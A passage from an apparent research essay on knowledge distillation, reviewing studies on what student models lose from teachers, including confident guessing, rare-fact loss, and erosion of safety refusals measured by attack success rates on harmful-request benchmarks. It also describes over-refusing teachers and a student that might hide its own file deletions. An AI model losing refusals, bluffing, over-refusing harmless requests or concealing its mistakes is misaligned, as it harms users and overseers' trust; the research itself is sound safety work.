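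Hooker and colleagues (*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, 2019) deleted many of the weights in image classifiers. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the compressed networks behaved very differently on a small set of images, many of them atypical or from underrepresented groups. These networks had no teacher, so the result is about capacity. Similarly, Lukasik and colleagues (*Teacher's Pet*, 2021) found that distillation could improve a student's average accuracy while reducing its accuracy on small subgroups. Students do not always lose rare classes, though. The student of Hinton and colleagues recognised most handwritten threes without training on any, because the teacher's soft labels for other digits contained information about threes.

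A student may agree with its teacher simply because both are right. To measure how much students copy, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models and compared distilled students with two controls. One control learned from the same data without a teacher. The other was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. The table covers three cases where the student was smaller than the teacher and relied mostly on the teacher's signal.

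| Task | Agreement with teacher, no-teacher control | Agreement with teacher, distilled student | Accuracy, no-teacher control | Accuracy, distilled student | Accuracy, best fake-teacher control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet photographs | 50.2% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 73.6% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 74.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.1% |

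In the first case the student copied almost nothing, and the fake teacher gave the best accuracy. In the other two, distillation raised agreement with the teacher by three or four percentage points, and the increase was larger on inputs the teacher got wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety concern because it suggests that distillation passes on a teacher's mistakes more readily than its strengths.

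Agreement may rise more on the teacher's mistakes partly because it starts lower there. Suppose a model trained without the teacher gives the teacher's answer on 90% of the inputs the teacher gets right and on 50% of those it gets wrong. If distillation removes a fifth of the disagreements in both groups, agreement rises by 2 points in the first group and by 10 in the second. These starting rates are invented, but the gains are close to what the researchers measured in Shakespeare models of the same size as their teacher, which were just over 2 points and up to 10. Shared mistakes are still good evidence that the student copied the teacher.

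The researchers also narrowed the Shakespeare student in steps, from the teacher's width to a tenth of it. The gain in agreement on correct answers shrank by a factor of about 2.4, and the gain on errors by a factor of more than 5. The student therefore lost this teacher's own quirks faster than the answers that the training text also supports. The models are tiny and choose among only 65 characters. If larger models behave the same way, a small student would tend to lose whatever it could learn only from its teacher, which might include unusual caution as well as unusual mistakes.

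### Better on average, worse at the extremes

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) distilled large translation models into smaller ones for five language pairs. The students trained on their teachers' translations, while control models of the same size trained on the original translations that the teachers had learned from.

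The students translated better than the controls on average but had more rare, extreme failures. Their output got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often, although the increase varied a lot and did not appear for Polish to English. They also completed more sentences from memory. One student saw only the start of a Polish phrase, which mentioned a Trinidad and Tobago team but no sport, and wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Of the training sentences they reproduced exactly, students could produce a 57% larger share than controls could from three quarters of the source or less. The students had seen only 18.4% of the original translations, the ones that the teacher happened to reproduce.

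Some of these faults came from the teacher's text. Before training the students, Dankers and Raunak trained the teacher a little longer on 500,000 sentences that it already translated closely and confidently. The students then got stuck repeating themselves about 59% less often, with little change in average quality. Extra training on randomly chosen sentences did not reduce the repetition.

The students retained very little of the translations that the teacher was least confident about. On poor-quality training pairs, they translated better than the teacher. Distillation thus filtered out some of the noise in the original data, but it can also remove correct translations that the teacher was unsure of because they are rare.

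### Facts that few texts mention

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open language models on text written by ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. Human raters judged them competitive with ChatGPT, but on tasks that were uncommon in the training text, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the small models and ChatGPT.

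He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, measured reasoning and factual recall separately. They started with a model of 1 billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion word pieces, and trained it on 60 billion more from a carefully chosen mixture. One version learned from the text alone, and another also learned from the probabilities predicted by a teacher with 7 billion parameters. With the teacher's help, the average score on reasoning tests rose from 26.1% to 36.1%, while recall of facts fell slightly, from 30.3% to 29.0%.

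The researchers trace this to differences in the teacher's confidence. The teacher was much surer of the next word in a worked calculation than in ordinary web text. They also sorted factual questions into five groups by how sure the teacher was of the answer. Before this stage began, the student had already learned 67% of the facts in the surest group and only 5% of those in the least sure group, so the teacher could give little help with most of the facts the student still had to learn. On the least certain facts, adding the teacher's vague predictions roughly halved how strongly training pushed the student towards the right answer.

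The 5% figure comes from a model trained without a teacher, so distillation did not cause that gap. Distillation itself did little harm, and He and colleagues reduced that harm by using the teacher only for the 20% of word pieces on which it was most certain, and ordinary training for the rest. The student then scored 44.7% on reasoning and 29.3% on recall of facts. After the usual final stages of training, the deficit in recall of facts disappeared.

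The students in these main experiments were all the same size, and the researchers varied the teacher. A teacher with 13 billion parameters improved reasoning less than the one with 7 billion. The researchers saw the same trade-off in a student of 360 million parameters from another model family. Smith and colleagues asked models for scholarly references, and their tests remain more direct evidence of how a model's own size affects its knowledge of rare facts, though those models were not students of a common teacher.

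### How a well-informed teacher can train a student to bluff

A small model that lacks a fact can still say so, but imitation can train it not to, even if the teacher is honest. For example, if the teacher knows the year almost every bridge in a country opened and the student knows only the years for famous ones, imitating the teacher's answers can train the student to give a year even when it doesn't know it.

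1. Developers collect questions about bridges with the teacher's answers, nearly all of which are confident and correct.
2. For a famous bridge, the student already has the fact, and training teaches it only to state the year in the teacher's manner.
3. For an obscure bridge, the student has nothing to retrieve. Memorising the year lowers its loss on one question. Learning to reply with a plausible year lowers its loss on every question of this kind.
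4. When users later ask about other obscure bridges, the student names a plausible year with the teacher's confidence.

The loss makes honest ignorance expensive. Suppose that the teacher gives the year for 97% of the obscure bridges and says "I don't know" for the other 3%, and that the student cannot tell which are which. If the student says "I don't know" with probability $q$ and otherwise spreads its guesses evenly over 50 plausible years, its average loss on these questions is

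$$L(q) = -0.03\,\ln q \;-\; 0.97\,\ln\frac{1-q}{50}$$

The loss is lowest, about 3.9 nats, at $q = 0.03$. A student that admits ignorance 97% of the time has a loss of about 7.2 nats. Training therefore pushes the student to admit ignorance only as often as the teacher does, even though the student knows none of the answers and 49 out of 50 of the years it names will be wrong.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this idea with two versions of Meta's language model LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They had each version answer a large set of trivia questions, kept its correct answers as training targets, and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". They then trained the smaller model on either its own targets or the larger model's, and tested it on 17,524 new questions. The results after five passes through the data were as follows.

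| Source of the training targets | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion model itself | 6,614 | 426 | 10,484 |
| The 13-billion model | 7,475 | 1,134 | 8,915 |

With the larger model's targets, the student gave 1,569 more answers, of which 708 were wrong. Over training runs of one to five passes, the number of wrong answers rose by an average of 125%. The student was guessing more, and across all five lengths of training combined, almost exactly half of the additional answers were wrong.

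Wee and Baghdadi point out that the larger model had answered more questions correctly, so its targets contained fewer cases of "I don't know". The student may simply have learned to say it less often, regardless of the question. Removing "I don't know" cases from the smaller model's own targets until the proportions matched would show how much of the effect depends on the mismatch in knowledge. The experiment also covers only one pair of models. The same mismatch could make a student withhold facts it knows, if the teacher's answer is "I don't know".

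### Is bluffing a loss of skill or of honesty?

The student's wrong answers came partly from its training data, not just from its size or a lack of knowledge. Wee and Baghdadi trained the same small model on two sets of targets. When trained on its own targets, it was wrong in 6% of the answers it attempted, compared with 13% when trained on the larger model's targets. The small model therefore had enough capacity to recognise many of the questions it could not answer, but the larger model's targets taught it to answer more of them anyway.

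It would also be misleading to call the student dishonest, because nothing in the experiment suggests that it was trying to make anybody believe something false. In Christiano's terms, the failure looks benign rather than malign. It would still cause problems for an overseer who assembles an answer from several students' subanswers, because a confident guess looks the same as a fact.

Researchers can also ask the student separately how sure it is. If it says that it was guessing, training has changed how it answers but left its knowledge of its own limits intact. If it is just as confident about its wrong answers, it may have lost that knowledge or never had it. It would be much more serious if the student defended answers that other evidence shows it does not believe, and this would count against the claim that aligned intent survives.

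Training on unfamiliar facts can also reduce a model's accuracy on facts it already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before this training reached 93% early on, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When they trained it only on facts it knew, there was no such fall.

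Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for why learning new facts made the model less accurate on old ones. Training might have taught it a general habit of answering regardless of what it knows, the new facts might have used up its capacity, or they might have interfered with similar old facts. To test these, they invented up to a million places and trained the model to say which country each was in. Names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", reduced accuracy on real places by up to 39 points. Random codes in place of names reduced it by at most 4 points, even with a million of them. A general habit of answering or a lack of capacity should have done similar damage in both cases, so they favour interference.

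Kaplan and colleagues did not measure whether the model bluffed about facts it had never known, so their result does not contradict Wee and Baghdadi's. They also took the facts from Wikipedia or made them up, whereas a distilled student would get them from a teacher. But a knowledgeable teacher's answers are bound to contain facts that are new to a small student, and many will concern people and places that resemble ones it already knows. To reduce the forgetting, they used a form of distillation. They saved a copy of the model early in training and penalised later versions for moving away from the copy's probabilities. Accuracy on known facts then fell by only 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

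### Robustness and calibration

Evidence suggests that students can lose robustness, the ability to cope with unfamiliar or deliberately difficult inputs, in ways that ordinary accuracy does not reveal. In the study of distilled code models that Wang cites, the students' performance also fell by up to 285% more under attack than the comparison models' did. That is the worst case reported, and a typical student may lose much less. Wang also cites work on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in which improvements on familiar examples did not guarantee robustness on unfamiliar ones.

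A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it claims to be 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. A student that copies its teacher's confidence will be overconfident wherever it is less accurate than the teacher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem for systems that act over many steps. A method of estimating confidence that suits the teacher will be too optimistic in situations that the teacher can handle but the student cannot. The student's early mistakes also lead it into situations that the teacher seldom encounters. According to the review, whether calibration transfers to smaller students "remains largely untested".

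Proposed remedies have not closed this gap. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) suggests that training on a teacher's soft probabilities should make students less prone to state falsehoods, but warns that a badly calibrated teacher may pass on its faults. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) notes that small models often struggle to judge how reliable their own claims are. It proposes on-policy distillation, in which the student marks the reliability of each part of its own reasoning and a stronger teacher corrects the result. This does not by itself give the teacher information about which facts the student has learned. If the student guesses that the bridge opened in 1934 and the teacher has the correct date, 1931, the correction would tend to push the student towards 1931, although learning to answer "I don't know" would help it more with other obscure bridges.

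### Turning slow deliberation into fast answers

An amplified teacher gives better answers because it takes more steps, and its student has to produce those answers in one step. The Go program in Silver and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) learned this way. A neural network guided a slow search through possible moves, the network was trained to predict the moves the search preferred, and the improved network then guided the next search. At the end of training, the network was a strong player without any search, with an Elo rating of 3,055, but the full program was rated 5,185. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and under the usual formula a gap that large means the weaker player wins about one game in 200,000.

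In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same language model as teacher and student. The model first answered questions using one of four slow procedures. The researchers kept the answers it gave consistently, then trained it to give them immediately.

| Slow procedure | Did it transfer? |
|---|---|
| Reword the question before answering it | Yes |
| Rewrite the prompt to leave out irrelevant or biased material | Yes |
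| Judge two answers by comparing them on separate criteria and combining the results | Yes |
| Work through a mathematics problem step by step | No |

The teacher and student had the same parameters, so the difference lay in computing time. The first three procedures probably work mostly by helping the model notice the right things, which it can learn to do at once. In a mathematics problem, however, each step depends on the result of the previous one, and a network has a fixed number of layers before it must begin its answer.

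What a small model can learn also depends on how it is trained. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with models that wrote out their steps and gradually removed the steps. A small model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without written working, with up to 99% accuracy, whereas ordinary training failed beyond four digits. The small model evidently had the capacity for the skill, but ordinary training did not develop it. Multiplication follows one fixed procedure, however, and a person who breaks up each new question differently is harder to imitate. In iterated amplification, a student may find it easier to copy a teacher that checks five aspects of a plan independently than one whose fifth subquestion depends on the first four answers.

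He and colleagues measured gains in reasoning, but their students could still write out their working, which is less demanding for a student than learning to answer immediately. Even with written reasoning, though, the teacher's probabilities may not favour a student's good reasoning. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question from small models and checked which ones a larger teacher's probabilities favoured. For a student with 4 billion parameters, they favoured a wrong answer over a right one on 22% to 27% of mathematics questions. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters on a hard test of knowledge, the share ranged from 60% with the smallest teacher to 66% with the largest.

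Such a teacher would push the student towards its own mistakes in on-policy distillation. The comparison adds up differences over the whole answer, so it may partly reflect a preference for short answers. Zhan and colleagues list overconfident falsehoods and a collapse of self-correction among the failures of badly taught students. They also deliberately altered some teachers so that the teachers kept their own scores but their students' performance collapsed, which shows that a teacher's score is a poor guide to what its students will learn.

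### Rare patterns over repeated rounds

Repeated training on model outputs adds a further way to lose rare behaviour, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose each new model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, and trains on $n$ outputs of the previous model. A pattern that makes up a fraction $p$ of those outputs is missing from the data altogether with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

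A pattern that appears once in a million outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of a million outputs. Once the pattern is missing, no later model can learn it from its predecessor. If it survives, it may by chance become more or less common in the next round, but it can still disappear in a later one.

According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), if each model trains only on the previous model's output, with no original data added, the models eventually produce a single outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its share at the start, so a one-in-a-million pattern almost always disappears. Real models also make errors of their own, and they lose rare or complicated patterns first, sometimes within a few rounds.

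How developers sample from the model can speed this up. Many use a temperature below 1 to get more predictable text. At a temperature of 0.5, a pattern with a probability of 1% and one common alternative falls to about 0.01%. If the next model learns this new rate and developers sample at 0.5 again, the pattern falls to about one in 100 million. Developers might notice the text becoming more uniform, but they would have to look for the missing pattern specifically to know it was gone.

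Keeping some original data in every round stops rare patterns from vanishing for good, although a model that needs many examples may still not learn them. If each round has a million training examples and a tenth come from the original source, a one-in-a-million pattern appears among the original examples in about one round in ten. Xie and Hu cite evidence that even a small proportion of model-written data can start the decline, but also results in which the loop stays stable if that proportion remains below a limit that depends on the task.

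Iterated amplification is a less extreme case, because a person takes part in each round and can restore caution that the student has lost, but only when a training question calls for it. If no question in a round involves, say, cancelling all of a company's bookings, the next student gets no new example of asking before doing so.

### The order of loss and what else could explain it

These studies measured different abilities in different students, so any order has to combine their results. Style seems to be the easiest to copy. Procedures that the student can write out step by step also transfer well, and the student usually knows common facts before distillation begins. Rare facts and long calculations without written steps are much harder to keep. This order broadly agrees with the allocation rule, although the difficulty with long calculations has more to do with computing time than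 with how often the skill is useful.

A student's ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge has no fixed place in this order. A student of any size can lose it if its teacher has much more knowledge, and a small student can keep much of it if the training answers match the student's own knowledge. A larger student would do better mainly because its knowledge would be closer to its teacher's.

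The order in which a student loses abilities is inferred from comparisons that measure somewhat different things. Dankers and Raunak compared students with models of the same size that had no teacher, which shows what distillation adds or removes, while Hooker and colleagues compared compressed networks with larger ones, which shows what is lost when a network is made smaller. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the rare facts were also the ones the teacher was least sure of, so a student might miss them because they are rare, because they are hard, or because the teacher's predictions were unreliable. A one-point fall in factual recall also cannot be compared directly with a ten-point rise in reasoning, since the tests differ in difficulty and in how much room they leave for improvement.

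Only the Shakespeare experiment changed the student's width in small steps while keeping the teacher and the data fixed. Using the same design with language models of useful size would distinguish between several of these explanations, particularly if one student were as large as the teacher. If rare facts came back as the student grew, that would suggest the smaller students lacked capacity, while facts missing even from the full-size student would suggest a problem with the teacher's answers or the training method.

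## Experiments on refusal and safe behaviour after distillation

Many experiments on safety after distillation start by counting refusals, because refusals are far easier to observe than good intent. Researchers send the student a fixed list of harmful requests before and after training, and an automatic judge decides which answers comply. The share that comply is the compliance rate (papers usually call it the attack success rate), and a lower rate is safer.

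### Harmless training data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three teacher-student pairs of language models on 11,435 harmless instructions, such as asking which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion. The students' developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. Half of the loss was the student's KL divergence from the teacher, and the other half was its error against reference answers that came with the instructions.

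The researchers also varied the prompt template, the fixed layout around a user's request. A chat template, unlike a plain layout, contains markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The table gives compliance rates on two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The researchers always tested with the chat template, whichever layout they used in training. In the last column, the student learned from the reference answers, without a teacher.

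| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain layout | Distilled, chat template | Chat template, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
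| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation with the chat template raised compliance in all six comparisons and more than tripled it in two. The plain layout did much less harm except to the LLaMA student on HarmBench, and that exception may depend on the choice of loss. Distilling the same student with reverse KL left its HarmBench rate at 12.6%, about where it had started. The plain layout also taught the students less, raising the overlap between their answers and the reference answers by 1 to 5 points, compared with 6 to 9 points for the chat template.

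Budathoki and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on the markers in the chat template. Safety training teaches a model to refuse in replies that follow those markers. If the model is then trained on thousands of examples in which a helpful answer follows the same markers, the link between the markers and refusal may weaken.

They also gave the teacher and the student different layouts, and compliance then stayed within 2.3 points of its starting value for both model families they tested. The largest increases appeared only when teacher and student both used the chat template. The researchers conclude that the student's template matters most, but this does not explain why a mismatched teacher prevented most of the increase in the Gemma student's compliance on SORRY-Bench. That student complied with 53.2% of requests after training in the chat template with no teacher, and with only 18.3%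 when its teacher read the same instructions in the plain layout.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) reports a similar loss in a copy of a medical model. The copy was trained only on harmless questions and answers. It gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 66% for its teacher and 46% for the model it started from. The copy had slightly more parameters than its teacher, so its size is an unlikely explanation. The teacher itself failed on two thirds of the prompts, so the copy also had little safe behaviour to learn from it.

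### Training on the teacher's refusals

One remedy is to include harmful requests in the training data, so that the student can learn from the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. OpenAI's o1-mini answered the prompts, and three smaller models were trained on its answers. The researchers then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data. O1-mini itself complied with 3.1% of the test prompts.

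| Student | Before | Trained on all the teacher's answers | Trained on short refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The Gemma student became 16.6 points more compliant, and the average over repeated runs was nearly as bad, at 19.7%. The Llama student's compliance rose slightly, within the noise, but the student gave fewer safe answers because more of its replies were irrelevant or made no sense. All three students also lost 5 to 8 points on a test of school mathematics.

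Zhang and colleagues blame the teacher's data for much of the damage. Another model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject without giving dangerous information. For example, if a user asks how armies have used poisons, the teacher can describe the history and leave out anything that would help someone make them. A student that copies such answers may learn to engage with the subject without learning what to leave out.

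The last column of the table supports this explanation. When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, two of the students became safer than they were before training, and the Gemma student's loss of safety shrank by more than half. The losses in mathematics remained, so they probably have another cause, such as forgetting during any narrow training. Short refusals may also teach a student to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). A test with only harmful prompts cannot detect this, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

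### Damage to the student or failure to copy?

All the students in these two studies could refuse harmful requests before distillation. If a student complies more often afterwards, training may have weakened its own safety behaviour, or it may have failed to learn the teacher's. The main difficulty in interpreting such experiments is that comparing the student before and after distillation does not show which of these happened.

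Budathoki and colleagues trained some students without a teacher, which helps to separate the teacher's effect from that of the training itself. Averaged over the six rows of the table, compliance rose by 15.5 points after distillation with the chat template and by 11.8 points after the same training without a teacher, so about three quarters of the average damage would have occurred anyway. The teacher's additional effect ranged from 17 points worse for the LLaMA student on HarmBench to 2 points better for the Gemma student on SORRY-Bench.

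The teachers may not have been very safe either. Budathoki and colleagues used teachers that had already been fine-tuned on instructions. In a separate test, such fine-tuning in the chat template raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's compliance with unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench from 12% to 46%. If the Gemma teacher in the main experiment had changed in the same way, its student, at 51%, matched it fairly closely.

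A lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause, because each student could refuse before training and its size did not change. Harmless data puts almost no loss weight on refusal, so there is almost no penalty for weakening it when training changes parameters it shares with other behaviours. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether good intent takes up more or less capacity than skill, but they do show that training can remove safe behaviour from a model large enough to have it.

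Most of the experiments also use only one size of student for each model family. Zhang and colleagues repeated theirs with larger students, all of which became less safe. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student became 0.9 points more compliant, compared with 2.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma student lost less safety than the 2-billion-parameter one, but a 13-billion-parameter Llama student lost more than the 8-billion-parameter one. Only the two Qwen students belong to the same generation of models, and one pair is too few to show a trend.

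*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a student copies its teacher. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters. The teacher's safety training began in pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text, while the student was pretrained on ordinary text. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects answers that the student writes, brought the student closest to the teacher's robustness. Distillation on text the teacher wrote could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training would.

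As with DAgger, the likely reason is that the teacher's text never includes a half-finished answer to a harmful request, so a student cannot learn from it how to stop. The teacher and student are the same size, so the result does not show what a smaller student would keep.

### Copying refusal without over-refusal

The most detailed success in the other direction comes from Li, An and colleagues (2026) in *SafeSteer*. They built a teacher that refuses almost everything, then trained a student to copy only its refusals of harmful requests.

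1. The researchers take a model that already refuses some harmful requests and find an internal direction associated with refusal. Adding that direction to the model's internal activations turns it into the teacher.
2. They compare the teacher with the original model on 160 harmless instructions and list the 50 word pieces whose probability the teacher raises most consistently. These include openings such as "Sorry" and words that explain a refusal, such as "illegal".
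3. The student, which starts as the original model, writes its own answers to 100 harmful requests. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, but only for the 50 listed word pieces.

Li and colleagues tested four models on seven collections of harmful requests and on 805 harmless instructions. For the harmful requests, the table shows results when the models always chose the most likely next word. An automatic search for typical refusal phrases identified refusals of the harmless instructions.

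| Model | Harmful requests: complied before | Harmful requests: complied after | Harmless: original refused | Harmless: teacher refused | Harmless: student refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 96.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 94.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

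The students did not inherit their teachers' over-refusal. One teacher would not say who Google co-founder Larry Page is, and another called cleaning a showerhead unsafe, but the students answered both questions normally. However, the two Qwen students, which improved the most on harmful requests, also refused more harmless ones than before, going from 18 to 32 of the 805 for one and from 11 to 22 for the other. These counts are rough because the search also counts any answer that contains a phrase such as "not recommended".

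Over-refusal probably failed to transfer because the student trained only on harmful requests, where the teacher's refusals were correct. The student could already partly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it could apply what it learned only to the harmful ones. Developers can therefore copy a useful part of a badly flawed teacher by choosing the training inputs. However, the student mostly strengthened a behaviour it already had, and Li and colleagues note that the method assumes a model that can refuse.

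The restriction to 50 word pieces also changes what the loss rewards. If $K$ is the list, the loss at each position in the answer is

$$\sum_{v \in K} p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The full KL divergence is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, but this partial sum is lowest when the student gives each listed word piece $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability. If the teacher starts its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time, the sum is lowest when the student does so about 33% of the time, so even a perfectly trained student would refuse less firmly than its teacher.

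When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to sum to one, three of the four students became safer, but their average scores on general tests fell by up to 4.8 points. Without the rescaling, scores changed by less than a point when the models chose the most likely word, but the smaller Llama student's average fell from 60.1 to 55.6 when the models sampled words in proportion to their probabilities.

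The list of word pieces matters a great deal. When the researchers drew it from the original model's answers rather than the teacher's, it was mostly line breaks, and training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with it raised the model's compliance on one test from 1% to 75%. Li and colleagues think this happened because the model's safety behaviour was concentrated in the first few words of its answers, leaving little to sustain a refusal after that.

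Several related methods use a version of the student's own model as its teacher. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the teacher is given a written safety policy, and the student is trained to behave the same way without it. The method uses reverse KL to keep the student away from answers that the policy rules out. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) addresses models that have lost their refusals through further training. The original model is the teacher on harmful requests, and the damaged model is its own teacher on ordinary tasks, so that it keeps what it learned in the further training.

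A student can become safer than its teacher. In *EOPSA* (2026), a student trained on selected tokens matched its fixed teacher's safety after about 200 training steps and then exceeded it. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports a trade-off between safety and expressiveness when a model learns from a copy of itself given extra guidance, and proposes recalibrating the teacher before distillation.

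### Learning to reason about safety

A student can also copy the reasoning behind a refusal. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant written safety policies, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers discard the policies, filter out the bad answers and train the student on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so the student has to reason about safety without seeing the policies.

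In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the reasoning of seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion, most of them publicly available distilled models. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. A weak teacher harmed its student's general ability. The 14-billion student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the 1.5-billion teacher's reasoning.

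The training made two students harder to manipulate in a test where another model repeatedly revised its requests to get a harmful answer. Compliance fell from 88% to 68% for a student with 1 billion parameters and from 68% to 18% for one with 7 billion. The larger student improved much more, which may be because safety reasoning needs capacity, but the two students also came from different model families and had different teachers.

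The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The researchers then compared each student with its base model, as it was before distillation. The two models differed less on unsafe answers than on safe ones, both in KL divergence and in internal state at the last word. They conclude that unsafe answers come from behaviour the student retained from its base model.

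They used this to pick, from the eight answers, the one whose internal state was least like the base model's. Compliance fell by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% of its previous value on three tests, but the method also lowered mathematics scores by an average of 8% and general knowledge scores by an average of 11%.

The selection method works, but the evidence that the student's unsafe answers come from its base model is weaker. Training gave the student a new style of reasoning that leads to refusals, and any answer that follows this style closely will differ from the base model's. Unsafe answers could therefore resemble the base model's only because they depart from the new style. For models that had received only ordinary instruction training, the selection reduced compliance by at most 2.3%, which fits both explanations. Researchers could test them by distilling the same reasoning into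 students of equal size whose base models differed in safety, and checking whether the students' unsafe answers differed in the same ways.

### Refusal as evidence of intent

A refusal rate reveals little about a model's intent. The teacher in *SafeSteer* refused almost every harmful request, but it also refused to identify a famous businessman, so it was evidently not weighing the risk of harm. A compliant answer is ambiguous too, because the student may have lost the knowledge it needed to recognise the danger.

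Some results suggest that refusal is partly a surface behaviour tied to familiar forms of input. Before distillation, Budathoki and colleagues sent their LLaMA student the same HarmBench requests in five layouts, and it complied with 12% to 36% of them, depending on the layout. The layout does not affect whether a request is dangerous. But an unfamiliar layout might also make a request harder for a small model to interpret, in which case the failure would be one of competence.

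Zhang and colleagues' experiments point the same way, since students learned short refusals better than careful answers that require judgement. But Pathmanathan and Huang's 7-billion-parameter student resisted requests that another model kept rewording. A student that had only learned to refuse familiar phrases would probably not have managed this. Neither result establishes what the students were trying to do.

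An experiment that separated intent from surface behaviour would need two teachers that refuse the same harmful requests, one that behaves carefully in many kinds of situation and one that has learned only to refuse. Researchers would distil each teacher into students with no safety training, in several sizes up to the teachers' size. They would also train a control of each size without a teacher. The training data would include refusals and ordinary conversations.

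The tests would then use situations in which the safe action is not a refusal. For example, a user might ask for help with a cleaning schedule that combines two products whose mixture gives off toxic gas, and a careful assistant would help with the schedule but point out the danger. An assistant managing a company's files might discover that it had deleted some by mistake, and a careful one would report it. The researchers would also ask each student separately whether it knew that the products were dangerous together or that the files were gone, to distinguish students that lacked the knowledge from those that had it but did not act on it.

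If the careful teacher's students behaved better in these situations than the other teacher's students, they would have learned something broader than refusal. Otherwise, distillation would have passed on only the refusals. Comparing students of different sizes would be most informative. If small students refused as often as large ones but no longer warned users or reported their own mistakes, refusal would have survived the loss of capacity and the broader disposition would not. Christiano's argument implies that the broader disposition would survive too, even in small students that were much worse at the tasks themselves.

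## Measurements of how compact a disposition is inside a model

Christiano's argument that good intent survives distillation rests partly on the hope that good intent takes up little capacity. A disposition, a general tendency that shows across many inputs, is easier for a small student to keep if its mechanism is small. In the example of a student with room for 200 of 1,000 skills, a mechanism a hundredth the size of a typical skill would be worth keeping if it mattered on more than about 1 input in 150,000.

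Researchers estimate the size of such mechanisms by looking for a direction in the model's activations that controls a behaviour, finding the smallest change to the weights that produces it, or removing weights until it disappears. Most of this work concerns the refusal of harmful requests, or a bad disposition that models can acquire from narrow training. Neither is the same as corrigibility, so the results are only indirect evidence about Christiano's hope.

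### One direction for refusal

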